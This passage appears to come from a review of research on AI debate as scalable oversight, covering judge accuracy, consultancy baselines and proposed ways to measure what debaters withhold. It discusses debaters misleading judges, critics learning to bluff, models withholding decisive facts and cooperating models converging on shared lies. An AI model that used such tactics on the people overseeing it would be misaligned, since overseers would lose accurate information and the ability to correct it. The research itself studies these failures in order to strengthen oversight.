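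Much of the benefit seems to come from showing the judge relevant passages. The judge became less accurate when the debaters could argue but not quote. It was more accurate with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments, because any free text gave the debater with the wrong answer more opportunity to mislead. Human judges in debates most often erred because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. In consultancies, they most often erred because they had failed to get the key quotations from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer.

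An experiment that hides a text from the judge mainly tests disclosure. If the judge would understand the decisive passage once it saw it, the debaters only have to show it. The experiment provides less evidence about whether debate helps with work that is too difficult for the judge even when nothing is hidden.

### Judges who can see the whole problem

On a mathematics or programming problem, the judge can have the same information as the debaters and still be unable to work out the answer. Bob then has to find a mistake in Alice's reasoning, and the judge has to recognise it as a mistake. This test is closer to the original problem of supervising a more capable model.

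*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested debate on both kinds of task. When the judge could not see the article, it was more accurate with debate than when answering alone, but less accurate than when it could read the article. On mathematics, programming and logic, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task, but those consultants defended the wrong answer half the time.

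The results were more useful for training when one model chose its own answer. In open consultancy, the judge believed the model about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong, so training on the judge's verdicts would have rewarded wrong answers about as often as right ones. In open debate, the judge accepted right choices a little less often but was much better at rejecting wrong ones. The researchers suggested that developers may have trained these models mostly to answer questions directly, and so given them little practice at judging disputes.

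### When a critic has something to add

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. A proposer answers a programming problem or puzzle, and a critic decides whether to agree. Both then write two rounds of speeches, each without seeing the other's speech for that round. For comparison, they used consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same answer with no critic.

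They report the judge's *macro-F1*, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight however common each is. If *A* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, *R* the number of wrong answers it rejects and *M* its total number of mistakes, then

macro-F1 = ½ [2*A*/(2*A* + *M*) + 2*R*/(2*R* + *M*)]

If 74 of 100 answers are right, a judge who accepts everything is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

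The table shows the change from consultancy to debate for all five pairings of debaters and judge. The shares of wrong answers accepted are approximate, because they combine two sets of counts from the paper. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some of its own checking.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts with checking |
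|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 61% → 33% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 49% → 22% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 70% → 47% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points | 42% → 42% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points | 38% → 43% | 67% → 53% |

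The three clear gains were 7 to 11 points of accuracy. The experiments were too small to rule out gains of up to 3 to 5 points of macro-F1 on the other two pairings.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions that must both hold for a debate to help its judge. The first is that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. A more obvious measure, whether the debating model is better at checking answers than at producing them, failed to predict the results. The debating model was better at checking in all five pairings, but in the last two its checking was no better than the judge's own.

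The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's claims. One programming problem asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. (A node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it.) The program being judged rejected only totals below *n*, but the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. The judge tried three nodes and a total of 3. Even the flattest tree, a root with two leaves, gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program was wrong. The same judge had accepted the program without the critic.

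The gpt-oss judge did the opposite. A program printed 4 for an input of zero when the right answer was 1, and Bob, the critic, disclosed this decisive argument. The judge still accepted the program with 99% confidence, replying that it had a special rule for zero, although it contained no such rule.

The five pairings can't show which condition matters more, because both conditions held in the first three and both failed in the last two. The results may also just reflect how capable the models were in general. Elasky and colleagues therefore treat the conditions as a hypothesis.

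#### What rebuttals added

They also tested a shorter debate in which the judge saw only the answer and the critic's first response. On the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict as in the full debate 94 to 99% of the time, and its macro-F1 was not measurably different. For the larger Qwen pairing, a full debate cost about 6 cents per problem and the shorter one about 2 cents.

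This result applies to judging answers from fixed models. Rebuttals might still matter in training, where a critic that never faces a reply can learn to bluff, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did with a weakened judge.

#### How much the comparison exaggerated the gain

The critic helps a stronger judge less. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model on the same debates, the judge's score after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while its score after debate stayed at about 0.84. The gain from debate therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

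The judge's instructions also affected the gain from debate. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test of the answer, and the 35B judge sometimes reported nonexistent bugs in correct programs. With a simpler prompt, its score after consultancy rose and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers regard as the more reliable estimate. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the gain was only 1.9 points, which could have been due to chance. However, the simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse, so researchers may need to adjust the instructions for each judge before comparing formats.

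### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) found that debate helped people but gave weaker models no general benefit. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The 507 human participants were divided among five versions of the experiment, and each judged only one exchange. They chose a statement and rated their confidence before and after the exchange, so each person's first answer served as the unaided baseline. About half began with a false belief about the general subject.

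| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Below 0.01 |

The human result is less decisive than the 16-point rise suggests. The group who read debates started ten points lower than the consultancy group. Someone who abandons a false belief and then guesses will be right half the time, so part of the rise could come from doubt alone. The debate group's final answers were 8.9 points more accurate than the consultancy group's. The reported percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, which would give this difference a standard error of about 7.6 points.

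People's confidence helped to identify the better verdicts. Of the participants who had read debates, including those who then discussed them in groups, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident. When several people's verdicts were combined in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate afterwards did not measurably improve accuracy.

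The researchers think debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. The models' training data probably included the relevant facts, which would explain why most of the models started above 80% and had little to gain. To give some judges an error to correct, the researchers instructed them to start from a false belief. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the false perspective and to abandon it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons.

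The size of the capability gap between judge and debater may also matter. Claude Sonnet 4 may know nearly as much as Opus 4.5, while a small model such as Gemma may be unable to assess the arguments. The researchers consider this explanation tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly and people differ from models in more than capability.

Other work doesn't show such a clear divide. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged controversial factual claims correctly 70.1% of the time after a debate, and GPT-4o did so 69.8% of the time. Models that played particular human judges reached 78.5% when the debaters also knew which person the model was playing. Debate did better than consultancy with every kind of judge.

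### Letting the debaters change their minds

A weak judge may do better if the debaters can settle some questions themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on expert-level questions in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two models start with different answers and look for the exact point where they disagree. After every turn, either model may adopt the other's answer. The judge was right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate, which is about what it would get by guessing between two answers.

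Their formula for the judge's accuracy shows why weak judges should benefit most. Leaving out small error terms, it is

*T* + *Dq*

where *T* is the chance that both models end with the right answer, *D* is the chance that they still disagree, and *q* is the judge's chance of choosing correctly when they do. In a debate with fixed sides, the models always disagree, so the judge's accuracy is just *q*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the models agree on the right answer 45% of the time, agree on a wrong one 15% of the time and otherwise still disagree. A judge who can only guess would be right 65% of the time with the cooperative method and 50% with debate. A judge with *q* = 0.80 would be right 77% of the time with cooperation and 80% with debate.

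Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason reliably. That assumption suits a test of fixed models, but rewarding two models for agreeing would bring back the problem of shared lies. Irving and colleagues made debaters compete because of this problem.

### When the supervised system gets much stronger

In *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues studied how the success of oversight depends on the gap in strength between the overseer and the system it supervises. They used four games, including debate, and measured the gap in Elo points, the units used to rate chess players. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. They also considered nested oversight, in which each system supervises a somewhat stronger one. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success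 rate of the four games at a given gap, but success in every game fell as the supervised system became stronger.

This need not conflict with the finding that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge, because a stronger critic can help the judge only while the judge can still check the arguments. If the proposer and critic both improve but the judge doesn't, the critic may find subtler mistakes that it can explain only with arguments the judge can't follow.

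### Measuring what debaters leave out

Judge accuracy is a poor measure of what debaters withhold, and none of the experiments above appears to have measured withholding fully. Khan and colleagues come closest by comparing judges who read a debate with judges who read the whole story. That comparison shows how much less accurate the debate judges were, but not what share of the relevant passages the debaters left out or whether they had noticed those passages.

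Researchers could measure this with evidence they have prepared themselves.

1. For each question, they write a file of relevant facts that together settle the answer, and give it to both debaters.
2. They ask a separate copy of each debater, with no debate to win, which facts bear on the question.
3. They run the debate and record which facts either debater states.
4. They have the judge decide from the question alone, from the debate, from a plain list of the facts that the debaters stated, and from the full file.

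Suppose there are 100 questions with ten facts each. All of the following numbers are invented.

| What the judge sees | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 50% |
| The debate | 78% |
| A list of the facts stated in the debate | 82% |
| All ten facts | 92% |

The debate falls 14 points short of the full file. Ten of those points are lost to facts that nobody stated, and four to how the debaters argued about the facts they did state. The second kind of loss also occurred in Khan and colleagues' experiment, among the judges who did better with quotations alone.

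Suppose also that the debaters state 600 of the 1,000 facts. They probably overlooked 150 of the 400 missing facts, because neither debater's copy listed them as relevant. At least one debater recognised each of the other 250 but didn't state it, so those were withheld.

To find out why, the researchers could repeat the debates with each debater's statements hidden from its opponent, and tell the debaters that they are hidden. If the debaters then disclosed 100 of the 250 facts, they had probably withheld those because of how the opponent might reply. They may have left out the other 150 for lack of space, or because those facts hurt both answers. Models that haven't been trained to win debates may not take the opponent's replies into account, so researchers should run this comparison before and after training. If training teaches debaters to withhold facts because of possible replies, the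 number of facts they disclose only when the opponent can't see them should rise.

A simple count treats every fact as equally important. Researchers could instead weight each fact by how much the judge's probability changes when they remove it from the full file. This fails when two facts provide the same information, because removing only one changes nothing. Researchers would need to remove such facts together.

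Giving some facts to only one debater would show how much the opponent contributes. Suppose that when only Alice has the facts that hurt her side, she states 10% of them, and that when Bob has them too, the judge hears 70%. The 60-point difference measures how much disclosure depends on Bob having the same evidence. It would give developers a reason to be wary of debates on questions where one debater is likely to know something the other doesn't.

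For mathematics and programming, researchers could plant known mistakes in a solution and record which ones the critic, Bob, mentions. They would again need to ask a copy of Bob to list every mistake it can find, because Bob might raise only the two that are easiest to explain. This test covers only the planted mistakes, so it would miss an objection that nobody anticipated and that Bob kept to himself.
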